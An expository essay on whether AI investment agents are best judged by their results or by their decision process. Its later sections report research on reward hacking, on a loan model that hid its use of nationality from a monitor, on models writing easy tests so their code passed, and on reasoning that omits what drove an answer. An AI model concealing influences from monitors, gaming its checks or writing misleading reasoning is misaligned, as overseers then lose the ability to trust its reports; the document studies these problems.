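A court can measure the loss from some poor decisions, such as the choice of share class at issue in *Tibble*, without considering the market. If an agent buys a version of a fund that charges 1 percent a year instead of an otherwise identical one that charges 0.2 percent, a client with $100,000 invested loses about $800 a year whether the fund rises or falls. A strict rule could require the company to refund that difference without making it responsible for the fund's performance.

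## Whether an agent's results come too late and too noisily to judge it by

The refund for an overpriced share class is easy to calculate because the extra fee doesn't depend on the market. An agent's judgment in choosing investments is harder to measure. If a year or two of returns reliably separated careful agents from careless ones, courts and clients would have little reason to study how an agent decides. Supporters of a results standard need returns to make this distinction, which supporters of a prudence standard assume they cannot make.

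### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Suppose a manager beats a suitable index by an average of α percent a year, and that this excess return varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ percent. After T years, luck will typically have moved the manager's average by σ/√T. By convention, statisticians look for an average at least 1.96 times that amount, because a manager with no skill would land that far from zero only about one time in twenty. Setting α equal to 1.96 × σ/√T and solving for T gives:

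T = (1.96 × σ/α)²

If α is 2 percent and σ is 6 percent, T is about 35 years. An extra 2 percent a year would roughly double a saver's final balance over that time, so the skill is valuable, but most careers are too short to prove it.

After 35 years, a manager with exactly this much skill would pass the test only half the time, because luck is as likely to put the measured average below 2 percent as above it. An 80 percent chance of passing would take about 71 years.

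Checking the account more often does not shorten the test. Monthly excess returns are on average a twelfth as large as yearly ones, but their standard deviation is smaller only by a factor of the square root of twelve. The test therefore needs twelve times as many observations, which take the same number of years to collect. Spreading the money over more unrelated bets shortens the test because it lowers σ. At a σ of 2 percent, the same manager could pass in about four years.

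### Pension sponsors who hired on past returns

Pension sponsors often act on much shorter records. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) studied 3,400 sponsors that hired and fired investment firms between 1994 and 2003. The sample included 8,755 hiring decisions covering $627 billion, according to NAPA Net the Magazine. The study compared managers' excess returns before and after sponsors hired or fired them. Sponsors tended to hire managers after large excess returns, which did not continue.

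LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* reports figures from a 2006 draft of the study. Newly hired managers of US shares had earned a total excess return of 12.0 percent over the three years before they were hired, but only 0.7 percent over the next three. Managers whom sponsors had fired for poor returns earned an excess return of 4.3 percent over the three years after they were fired. In the 660 cases where the researchers could match a firing with a hiring, sponsors would on average have done better by keeping the old manager, even before the costs of switching.

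Luck could produce much of this pattern. If yearly excess returns have a standard deviation of 6 percent, three-year totals have a standard deviation of about 10 percent. Roughly one in eight managers with no skill will then beat the index by 12 percent or more over three years, so a sponsor who looks for such records will find many managers who were only lucky.

Past returns were some guide to later returns among managers of international shares. These managers had earned 15.5 percent before sponsors hired them and still earned 9.8 percent afterwards, which may reflect skill or a poorly fitting benchmark. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023), a follow-up study of 5,245 decisions from 2002 to 2017, found that personal connections influenced hiring about as much as past performance did. The managers that sponsors hired earned 0.93 percent less over three years than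 others available for the same job. Public pension systems accounted for the whole shortfall.

### Outcome bias

Results can also mislead someone who knows everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to –3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with a man's heart operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and –0.05 when the man died.

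In another experiment, forty students used a scale from 30 to –30 to rate a man's choice between $200 and an 80 percent chance of winning $300. They rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 on average if he won and –6.5 if he lost. They also rated taking the $200 lower if they learned that the gamble would have paid off, at 9.3 compared with 15.1 if it would have paid nothing. A beneficiary might likewise blame a trustee for sensibly declining to buy a stock that later soared.

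Most people know that they shouldn't judge a decision by its outcome. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the medical experiment whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but outcomes had affected their ratings too. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one outcome, as a judge would, and the effect was larger than in the original experiment.

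Outcome bias is an argument against judging by results, but it also weakens the prudent-process standard in practice. The no-hindsight rule requires judges to ignore the outcome, which people find very hard to do. A firm that reviews an AI agent's trades can avoid the problem by removing the outcomes from the files before the reviewers see them, but a court usually can't, because the loss is the reason for the lawsuit.

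Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are useful evidence when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. A large loss should therefore make a reviewer more suspicious of an agent whose deployer kept no records than of one with complete records.

### Copying and rerunning an agent

Unlike a human manager, who can trade each month only once, an AI agent can trade the same month a hundred times or work through 1,000 different cases in an afternoon. This might seem to remove the 35-year wait.

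Rerunning an agent removes only the luck that comes from its own randomness. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can make different trades from the same information. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six models on three periods of US stock market history, each lasting most of a year. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run is weak evidence of which model is better. A hundred reruns would average out this variation, but they would all share the same market. If the agent happened to favor technology shares in a year when they rose, every rerun would look good.

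Testing different cases is more useful, but only to the extent that their results are independent. Statisticians measure how closely results move together by their correlation, ρ, which is 0 for unrelated results and 1 for results that always move together. If every pair among N cases has the same correlation, the cases contain as much information as this number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N – 1)ρ)

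If the outcomes of an agent's cases have a correlation (ρ) of just 0.05 with one another, 1,000 cases are about as informative as 20 independent ones. Adding more cases hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20.

Suppose someone gives 1,000 copies of an agent different portfolios, each with the 2 percent advantage and 6 percent variation from the earlier example. If the correlation between the copies' results is 0.05, they count as about twenty independent cases, and their average would reveal the agent's skill in under two years. At a correlation of 0.5, they count as only about two, and the test would take about 17 years. The tester therefore has to measure the correlation as well as count the copies.

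Trading agents can behave very similarly. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) analyzed two groups of agents that their company operated. In the first, agents all running the same model traded cryptocurrency tokens with users' real money. On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. In the second group, which mostly traded with simulated money, treating every position as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. The positions therefore provided about as much information as one-sixth that number of independent positions.

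Using different models may not help much either. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models' forecasts for all 104 matches and found that they rarely disagreed about the winner. When one was wrong, the others usually were too.

### Why tests on past data mislead

Testers can get decades of results quickly by replaying old markets, but a language model may have read about those markets in training. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, no data and asked it how individual stocks had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the stocks correlated at 0.69 with the actual ranking. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could have been due to chance.

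A model that has memorized which shares rose can make excellent trades without any investment skill. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes a proof that once a model has memorized the results, nobody can tell from its predictions whether it can forecast. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) supports this with a measure of how well a Llama model had memorized each company and period. Better memorization was correlated with better forecasts only up to December 2023, when the model's training data ended.

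One solution is to hide the names and dates. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, gave a model only price data, and it still recommended buying more of one Chinese stock as a "defensive blue-chip". Given the same numbers with the stock codes hidden, the model declined to trade in all 25 test cases. They then tested ten models over 548 trading days with names and dates hidden. The returns came largely from general market movements and from favoring certain types of stock, and only one model's choice of individual stocks came close to breaking even.

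Hiding names makes the results more trustworthy but the task less realistic. The agents in that test saw only prices and figures calculated from them, while a prudent investor would also read company filings and fee schedules. Testers can instead use only events after the model's training data ended, but that leaves a short record, especially for newer models.

Careless timestamps can also let future information into a test on old data. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. When headlines were matched to prices by date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32 percent per trade. But many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was trading on news that had not yet been published. With the correct publication times, and trading from the next morning, it lost 0.07 percent per trade.

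### What recent tests can establish

Live tests avoid these problems because the future has not happened yet, but they are short. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five models trade cryptocurrencies and US shares with simulated money from April 13 to May 13, 2026. Each model ran in several versions, and the accounts in the version that had to follow written trading rules gained between 3.1 and 5.8 percent. Luck alone would typically move even a portfolio with annual volatility of only 6 percent by about 1.7 percentage points in a month. These accounts fell by 4 to 6 percent at their worst, so they were probably more volatile than that, and the test cannot show which model invests best.

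It does show that measures of process can be much steadier than returns. As the month went on, pairs of models swapped places in the return rankings 19 to 29 times, depending on the version. In the rankings for how well the models used tools, memory, rules or teamwork, they swapped only 0 to 8 times. Two models earned almost the same return (5.8 and 5.7 percent), but the first obeyed the mandatory trading rules in 88 percent of its decisions and the second in 68 percent. A client who looked only at returns would have missed this difference. But a stable score is not necessarily meaningful, and another language model assigned some of these scores.

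Forecasting produces results sooner. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. In the World Cup test, the betting market scored 0.469 and the best agent 0.471, but 104 matches are far too few to tell whether such a small gap reflects a real difference in skill. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that an agent could beat a busy prediction market by only about 0.01 to 0.03. If the difference between the agent's score and the market's has a standard deviation of 0.15 from question to question, detecting an advantage of 0.02 would take about 216 independent questions, and detecting 0.01 about 860.

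Current tests are close to the smaller of these sizes. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) used 229 questions from ForecastBench, which releases new ones every two weeks, and 126 prediction-market questions from a single week. If the correlation between questions were only 0.01, the 229 would provide as much evidence as about 70 independent questions. A few more months of questions on unrelated subjects could still provide enough evidence to judge a forecasting agent, which is much less time than 35 years.

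Larger studies of trading can provide evidence about agents in general, even if they can't rank them. Wang measured each agent's alpha, the return left after subtracting what its market and style exposure would have earned. Across 91 runs, the standard error of a year's alpha was typically about 7.2 percent, so an agent would have needed an alpha of around 14 percent to stand out, and none did. Wang also scored 9,101 individual purchases and sales against the return of an S&P 500 fund over the next five days. On average, the agents' decisions trailed the fund by 0.10 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percent. That is fairly good evidence that these agents had no large advantage in choosing stocks.

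Serious faults can show up quickly in results. In the second group studied by Barton and colleagues, less than seven weeks of trading was enough to identify a dangerous configuration. Of the group's 6,400 positions, 205 ended in forced closure because losses had used up too much of the money backing them. Most of these positions were simulated, and the simulation's closure rule took effect roughly twice as late as the real exchange's, so real trading would probably have caused more forced closures. Agents that followed recent price trends and traded at the highest frequency setting held about 11 percent of the positions but accounted for 128 of the forced closures. Trend-following agents on lower frequency settings had none in 411 positions.

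The researchers also found a fault that they could have seen without any results. Agents typically took positions worth five times the money behind them in both calm and volatile markets, though a careful trader would usually borrow less in volatile ones. Barton and colleagues recommend studying agents' choices because a pattern in choices can become clear in a day, while a pattern in profits takes weeks.

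### Which tasks need a process standard

A process standard is justified when results cannot distinguish a careful agent from a careless one before somebody has to act, for example by renewing a contract or compensating a client. A tester can measure whether a particular task meets this condition.

The tester could build a deliberately careless version of the agent, such as one that never opens a fee schedule. The tester would run both versions on the same cases and measure the average difference in results, how much that difference varies, and how strongly the cases are correlated. The same calculation as before gives the number of independent cases needed to detect the difference. If the task won't produce that many in the time available, the agent's process is the better basis for judgment.

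Wang ran a similar experiment with two models, swapping the news between companies so that an agent considering one company read headlines about another. In 18 pairs of runs, the agents with the wrong news earned 2.2 percentage points less on average, but the margin of error ranged from 5.3 points less to 1.1 points more. The news may have been worthless, but the test could not rule out that the swap caused a serious loss. A reviewer who compared the agents' inputs with the original headlines would have noticed the mistake immediately.

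| Task | When results are available | Better basis for judging the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending money to the right account | Within days, with little noise | Results |
| Choosing the cheaper of two identical share classes | Immediately | Results |
| Forecasting events a few weeks away | After several hundred fairly independent questions | Results for the agent as a whole, process for a single forecast |
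| Picking shares each week | After years, or decades for a small advantage | Process, with results used to find serious faults |
| Building a retirement portfolio | After decades | Process |
| Avoiding a rare but ruinous loss | Possibly never, until it happens | Process and tests with invented emergencies |

An agent's good overall record does not settle a complaint about one decision. If an agent gives an event a 70 percent chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been sound. Ten thousand earlier forecasts could show that events the agent rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time, but not whether it checked the facts before making the forecast that lost a client money.

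## Whether a careful process leads to better results

A prudence standard protects clients only if careful decisions tend to turn out better than careless ones. For some tasks they clearly do. An agent that reads the fee schedules will nearly always find the cheaper of two otherwise identical share classes, while one that picks at random will find it half the time. It is much less clear that more research helps someone pick shares or forecast events. If it doesn't, a standard that requires research would raise costs without benefiting clients.

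### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people have to justify how they made a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for how it turned out and aren't asked for their reasons. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, notes that most real systems mix the two.

Early laboratory experiments mostly favored process accountability over outcome accountability. People who had to answer for outcomes became anxious, paid less attention and were more likely to stick with a failing choice. In a 1996 study in which subjects judged other people's attitudes, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates pointed out that outcome accountability, like shouting "get a hit" to a baseball batter, gives people a reason to do well but no guidance on how.

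Later results were more mixed. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three experiments in which people combined several pieces of information into one judgment. Process accountability consistently helped in simple tasks, where each piece of information counts separately, but had no such advantage in complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. Investing often resembles the complex tasks. A high dividend yield, for example, may mean that a company pays generous dividends or that its share price has just collapsed. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no benefit, as its title states. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, found that accountability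 generally did not improve performance on tasks with a large element of chance, and sometimes made it worse.

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so people had little chance to learn from their results. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency, ran one from August 2014 to June 2015. Its 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Those in the main comparison took a 90-minute course in forecasting methods, which taught them, for instance, to start from how often similar events had happened. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy alone, on process alone, or equally on both.

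The process score was more rigorous than any measure a court uses. Half of it was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in the tournament's first three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, trained forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful each participant's written reasons were. About 11 people rated a typical explanation.

The researchers measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.5. They averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The group accountable for accuracy scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The accuracy group's lead over the process group grew over the season. Among individuals the difference was much smaller, about 0.02, and it disappeared on another measure of accuracy.

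A separate group that was not held accountable for anything scored 0.41. This suggests that either kind of accountability is better than none, but the comparison is weak because the researchers recruited this group differently and gave it no training.

In every group, people who reported using more of the course's methods forecast more accurately. According to the researchers, the process group did worse because people who answer for their methods tend to keep following the guidelines, while people who answer for results are freer to experiment and drop what isn't working. But the tournament was unusually good for learning by experiment. It had more than 130 questions with clear answers, and participants accountable for accuracy received new scores about three times a month. A trustee investing for a child who will need the money in twenty years gets no comparable feedback. The finding therefore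 supports outcome accountability mainly for tasks in which an agent's results arrive quickly and often.

The process group explained its forecasts more persuasively. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6 percent of the time after reading its explanations, compared with 8.2 percent for the accuracy group's. Readers who changed their forecasts usually improved them, but they gained no more from the process group's explanations than from anyone else's.

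### How trusts changed after the reform

The switch to the prudent investor rule is the closest thing to a test of the legal standard itself. *Did Reform of Prudent Trust Investment Laws Change Trust Portfolio Allocation?* (Sitkoff, 2007), an early study of how the switch affected trusts' investments, found that trusts moved substantially from government bonds into shares, partly because of the reform.

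The later study of bank trust departments, which found that the banks with the smallest trusts did not join this shift, also examined how trustees managed the extra risk. Banks normally set a target range for each trust, such as 55 to 65 percent in shares. If a rising market pushes the proportion to 70 percent, the trustee is supposed to rebalance by selling some shares. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff could not observe these sales directly, so they looked for signs of them in the year-end values of trust assets.

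After the reform, trust assets did not follow the stock market's full-year return more closely, as they would be expected to if trustees had simply bought more shares and held them. They did become more closely tied to the market's return from January to September, as one would expect if trustees were rebalancing before the year ended. The link with the market also weakened in years when shares rose but stayed strong in years when they fell. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff suggest that trustees who must keep paying beneficiaries have less cash to buy shares in a falling market. Wider diversification might explain part of the pattern, but not all of it.

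This is reasonable but indirect evidence that the law changed how trustees worked, not that beneficiaries ended up better off. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff decline to say whether the new portfolios were the best, because experts disagree about how much market risk a given trust should take. Higher returns would not have settled the question either, since they could simply reflect a rising market.

### Expensive funds in 401(k) menus

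Fees allow a clearer test, because a committee knows them when it chooses a fund. In *Beyond Diversification*, Ayres and Curtis (2015) examined the 2010 menus of 3,534 401(k) plans, which together held about $120 billion. ERISA required the people who chose these menus to act prudently.

Participants in the average plan bore costs 0.78 percentage points a year higher than those of ordinary index funds. If index funds earned 5 percent a year, $10,000 would grow to about $55,200 in 35 years, but to only about $42,500 with the extra cost. In 16 percent of the plans, fees were high enough to cancel the entire tax advantage of a 401(k) for a young worker, not counting any employer contribution.

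Savers caused some of the extra cost by picking expensive funds when cheaper ones were available. But even someone who chose perfectly from the average menu would have paid 0.43 points more than the benchmark. The extra cost did not seem to buy better service. Employees in expensive plans were less likely to participate, contributed less and chose worse portfolios.

Ayres and Curtis also looked for "dominated" funds, which a careful person could have recognized as bad choices at the time. Roughly, a dominated fund adds almost nothing to diversification and costs at least half a percentage point a year more than a similar fund on the same menu. If the menu has no similar fund, the comparison is with the average similar fund elsewhere. They found at least one dominated fund in 52 percent of the plans. Over the next three years, dominated funds returned at least 0.6 points a year less than other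 funds. Those with a cheaper equivalent on the same menu trailed it by more than a point.

The data don't show whether the duty of prudence works, because they contain the plans' menus but not the committees' minutes, which might show who had compared fees before choosing. Many committees may have done very little, since, as Ayres and Curtis note, only the largest and most extreme plans are worth a lawyer's time to sue. Plans without a dominated fund held nearly four times as much money on average as plans with one. Larger plans may have more careful committees, but they can also negotiate lower fees.

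The sample left out plans without full fee data, so it underrepresents both very small and very large plans, and mutual fund fees have fallen since 2010. Still, the sample shows that many committees under a legal duty of prudence chose funds that are hard to defend.

Ayres and Curtis put part of the blame on courts that ask how a committee chose a fund instead of whether the choice made sense. In *Tibble*, for example, the appeals court held that the fiduciaries erred by failing to consider the cheaper institutional shares, rather than by offering the expensive ones. A court can judge a fund by the fee printed in its prospectus without the hindsight involved in judging it by its later returns. Ayres and Curtis would therefore require a fiduciary to explain why each questionable fund belongs on the menu, and good records could support that explanation but not replace it.

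A reviewer can ask whether an AI agent's choice was defensible on the information available that day, as well as whether the agent followed the right steps. This added test is easy to apply and usefully corrects a process standard. An agent that retrieves 20 prospectuses and then buys a dominated fund has made a bad decision, regardless of how thorough its log looks or what the fund later earns.

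### Rewarding steps or answers in AI training

AI developers have to decide whether to reward process or results when they train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behavior that earned a high reward more likely. Outcome supervision bases the reward on the final answer alone, while process supervision bases it on each step of the reasoning. A model that makes two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out gets full marks under outcome supervision but not under process supervision.

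Uesato and colleagues compared the two methods in 2022 on school-level math word problems. Both led to about the same share of wrong answers, and outcome supervision needed much less human labeling. But correct reasoning steps required feedback on the steps, or an automatic grader that imitated such feedback. The best of their methods cut the share of correct-answer solutions with faulty reasoning to 3.4 percent, from a previous best of 14.0 percent.

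In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a bigger advantage from grading steps on harder problems. They trained a model to grade solutions using about 800,000 steps that people had labeled good or bad. When the model picked the best of many attempts at each problem, 78 percent of its picks were correct, compared with about 72 percent for a grader trained only on final answers.

Developers nevertheless came to rely heavily on outcome rewards in subjects such as math and coding, where a program can check the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way in 2025. It said it had given up on rewarding steps because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and because a model can learn to exploit an automatic grader. R1's success fits the forecasting tournament's result, since a model that solves math problems also gets fast, clear feedback on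 a huge number of cases.

Rewarding a model for outcomes works less well when the check on those outcomes is imperfect. The model may then learn to score highly without doing what its developers wanted, which is called reward hacking. For example, an investment agent rewarded for its clients' one-year returns could learn to take risks that usually pay off within a year but occasionally ruin a client.

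### MONA: approval in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to prevent some reward hacking. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens each action according to the reward it earns immediately plus the rewards that follow later, so a model can learn to do something in step one that pays off only in step five. MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgment in their place:

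Ordinary training: immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA: immediate reward + overseer's approval of the action

The overseer may look as far ahead as they like when deciding how useful an action will be, but they must predict its consequences without waiting to see them. UPIA similarly bars courts from judging by hindsight.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash handled invented applications for $5,000 loans. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A second copy of the model monitored the rewriting and penalized any reference to nationality. The researchers had set up the data so that the "correct" decision was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. Whether applicants earned more than they spent predicted that decision only 70 percent of the time, so a model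 that ignored nationality could be right only about 70 percent of the time.

With ordinary training, the model beat that limit. The monitor detected almost nothing, giving an average penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English, and to use that wording when it made the decision. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers swapped only the nationalities. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference. Both models had received the same rewards and penalties at each step, and their training differed only in whether the reward for the final decision also strengthened the rewriting that came before it.

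The monitor probably did not cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before the training began.

The rewritten applications looked proper, which is worrying for a prudence standard. A reviewer who checked whether the agent had removed nationality would have passed nearly all of them, even though nationality determined who got a loan. This case doesn't show how often an agent's own account of its reasons is misleading in this way.

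A programming experiment shows that a better process can get better results, which the loan experiment couldn't show because the researchers had arranged for the improper method to score higher. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and its programs passed them but did badly on a separate, more thorough set. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the thorough ones, averaged over ten training runs. Judging each action in advance produced better programs because scores on the model's own tests were a poor guide to quality.

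The approval has to be independent of the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task. The hidden hints about nationality came back, because rewrites containing them led to higher-scoring decisions and so received more approval. A firm that trained its investment agent on reviewers' scores would have the same problem if the reviewers could see how each trade turned out.

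A model trained with MONA will not learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, because the overseer approves only of actions whose value they can see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, to get such a move from a model trained with MONA. A prudence standard has the same disadvantage for clients, because an agent that found a profitable but puzzling strategy could not justify it to a careful reviewer. Most clients should probably accept this, since a strategy that nobody can explain is more likely to be lucky or dangerous than brilliant.

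MONA also does nothing about misconduct that takes only one step, such as telling the overseer what they want to hear. The experiments with language models had only two steps and used a small model. In the coding task, the researchers told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to try better monitoring first.

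### A study that could settle the question

The direct way to test whether careful decisions turn out better is to grade the process before anyone knows the result. Researchers would collect the files from several thousand decisions by AI agents. Reviewers would grade each file for care against a fixed list of criteria, without knowing which agent made the decision. Once the results were known, the researchers would calculate how closely they correlated with the grades.

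The Good Judgment Project ran a similar test with people. Raters who did not know a forecaster's accuracy or group gave 105,216 ratings to 9,812 written explanations. Forecasters with higher-rated explanations were more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.27. The relationship is real but weak, since the ratings account for only about 7 percent of the variation in accuracy.

The ratings also depended heavily on length. The process group's explanations were rated higher than the accuracy group's, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the explanations' length and the number of course methods they used. AI agents can easily write long explanations. A study of agents should therefore include some long, polished files for decisions in which the agent checked nothing, to test whether reviewers can spot them.

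A correlation between care and good results would not prove that the care caused them, because a talented forecaster might be good at both forecasting and explaining. Researchers could test this more easily with AI agents than with people, by giving the same model the same cases and deciding at random whether it may open the fee schedules, or whether it reads five documents or fifty. If research matters, the results should improve along with the reviewers' scores.

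To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of r, the study would need roughly 8/r² independent cases. That is about 110 cases for a correlation of 0.27 and about 800 for 0.1. For weekly share picks, luck could easily reduce the correlation to 0.03, which would require nearly 9,000 cases, and picks made in the same week are not independent. The study could sensibly start with forecasts a few weeks ahead and choices between funds with different fees.

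The researchers should report each task separately, because care may improve results in one and not in another. If the scores predicted accuracy in forecasting but not returns from picking shares, a court would have good reason to expect a forecasting agent to do its research. It would have less reason to credit an agent for spending a client's money on elaborate research into individual companies when a cheap index fund was available.

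## Whether an agent's written reasoning shows how it decided

A reviewer who checks an agent's records for evidence of care mostly reads what the agent wrote. Many AI models produce text while working towards an answer or an action, and this written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, can resemble a conscientious trustee's notes. An agent may write that it bought a fund for its low fee when it actually bought the fund because it came first on a list. A court that trusts the text will then mistake a careless decision for a prudent one. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the model's output.

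### Hint tests

A model's internal calculations are too complicated for anyone to simply look up which consideration decided an answer. Researchers therefore add a consideration of their own and watch for its effect. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, note its answer, and ask again with a hint that points to a different option. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by a letter the model had not chosen. If the model switches to that letter, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

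Faithfulness rate = switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which used six kinds of hint. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models, acknowledged the hints that changed their answers only 25 percent and 39 percent of the time, respectively. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation was not evidence of a faithful one. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they did so more often but acknowledged it less than 2 percent of the time.

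Young ran the same kind of test on DeepSeek-R1 and 11 other models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of the six kinds of hint, for 41,832 answers in all. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in those cases ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training methods and model family predicted the rate better than size did.

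Acknowledgment also varied by the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 35.5 percent of hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer and 53.9 percent of hints that indicated which answer someone favored. Both influences are common in investing. An agent may be reviewing a fund it bought last quarter, or working for a client who has already named a favorite share, and its written reasoning could omit that influence and read as a fresh analysis.

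Words acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. A court would therefore want to see the reasoning as well as the explanation the client received. The reasoning may be difficult to get, because developers have reasons to withhold the raw text. Competitors could train models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

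These rates are less exact than their decimal places suggest. Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods and got rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Suppose a commission sways an agent in 10 of its 100 purchases, and the agent's reasoning mentions the commission only when it had an effect. At an acknowledgment rate of 40 percent, a reviewer finds four of the ten. The commission still swayed six of the other 96 purchases, or about 6 percent, so the reviewer learns little from the absence of a mention. At 90 percent, it swayed only one of the remaining 91. A mention is strong evidence of influence at either rate, but the absence of one is good evidence against influence only if the model usually acknowledges it.

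*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* criticizes hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint that a professor favors option C might lead a model to look at C again and find a good argument for it. The text would then give the argument that settled the answer but leave out what prompted the second look. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on it, so searching the text for the hint can mislead whether or not the hint appears.

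The hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. The researchers asked models separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, which suggests that a leaning towards "yes" produced the answers. The rate was as high as 13 percent for some commercial models, but only 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These are the two models that did badly on Anthropic's hints. The low figures are encouraging, although this test can detect only one kind of unfaithfulness.

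### What developers report about current models

The leading developers do not publish comparable rates for the models they now sell. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed up to mid-October 2026. None of the three companies reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and the tests they do report differ.

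Davies and Bearman want several tests because written reasoning can mislead in several ways. Hint tests detect reasoning that a model composed to justify an answer it had already reached. Researchers can also delete or alter part of the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse. If it doesn't, the model probably did not depend on the text's content. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If performance then drops, the model was relying on something in the exact wording that a reader could not see.

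Developers' disclosures suggest that the reasoning of some of the strongest models is becoming less informative. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what it writes there. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Its concerns about Astra evading monitors are based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them.

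OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the flagging system read the models' reasoning, as OpenAI's internal monitoring does, Astra might have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less.

Davies and Bearman report that Google has called Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its past models, though still legible and informative. Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but the results are improving in its more powerful models.

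### A penalty on what the reasoning says

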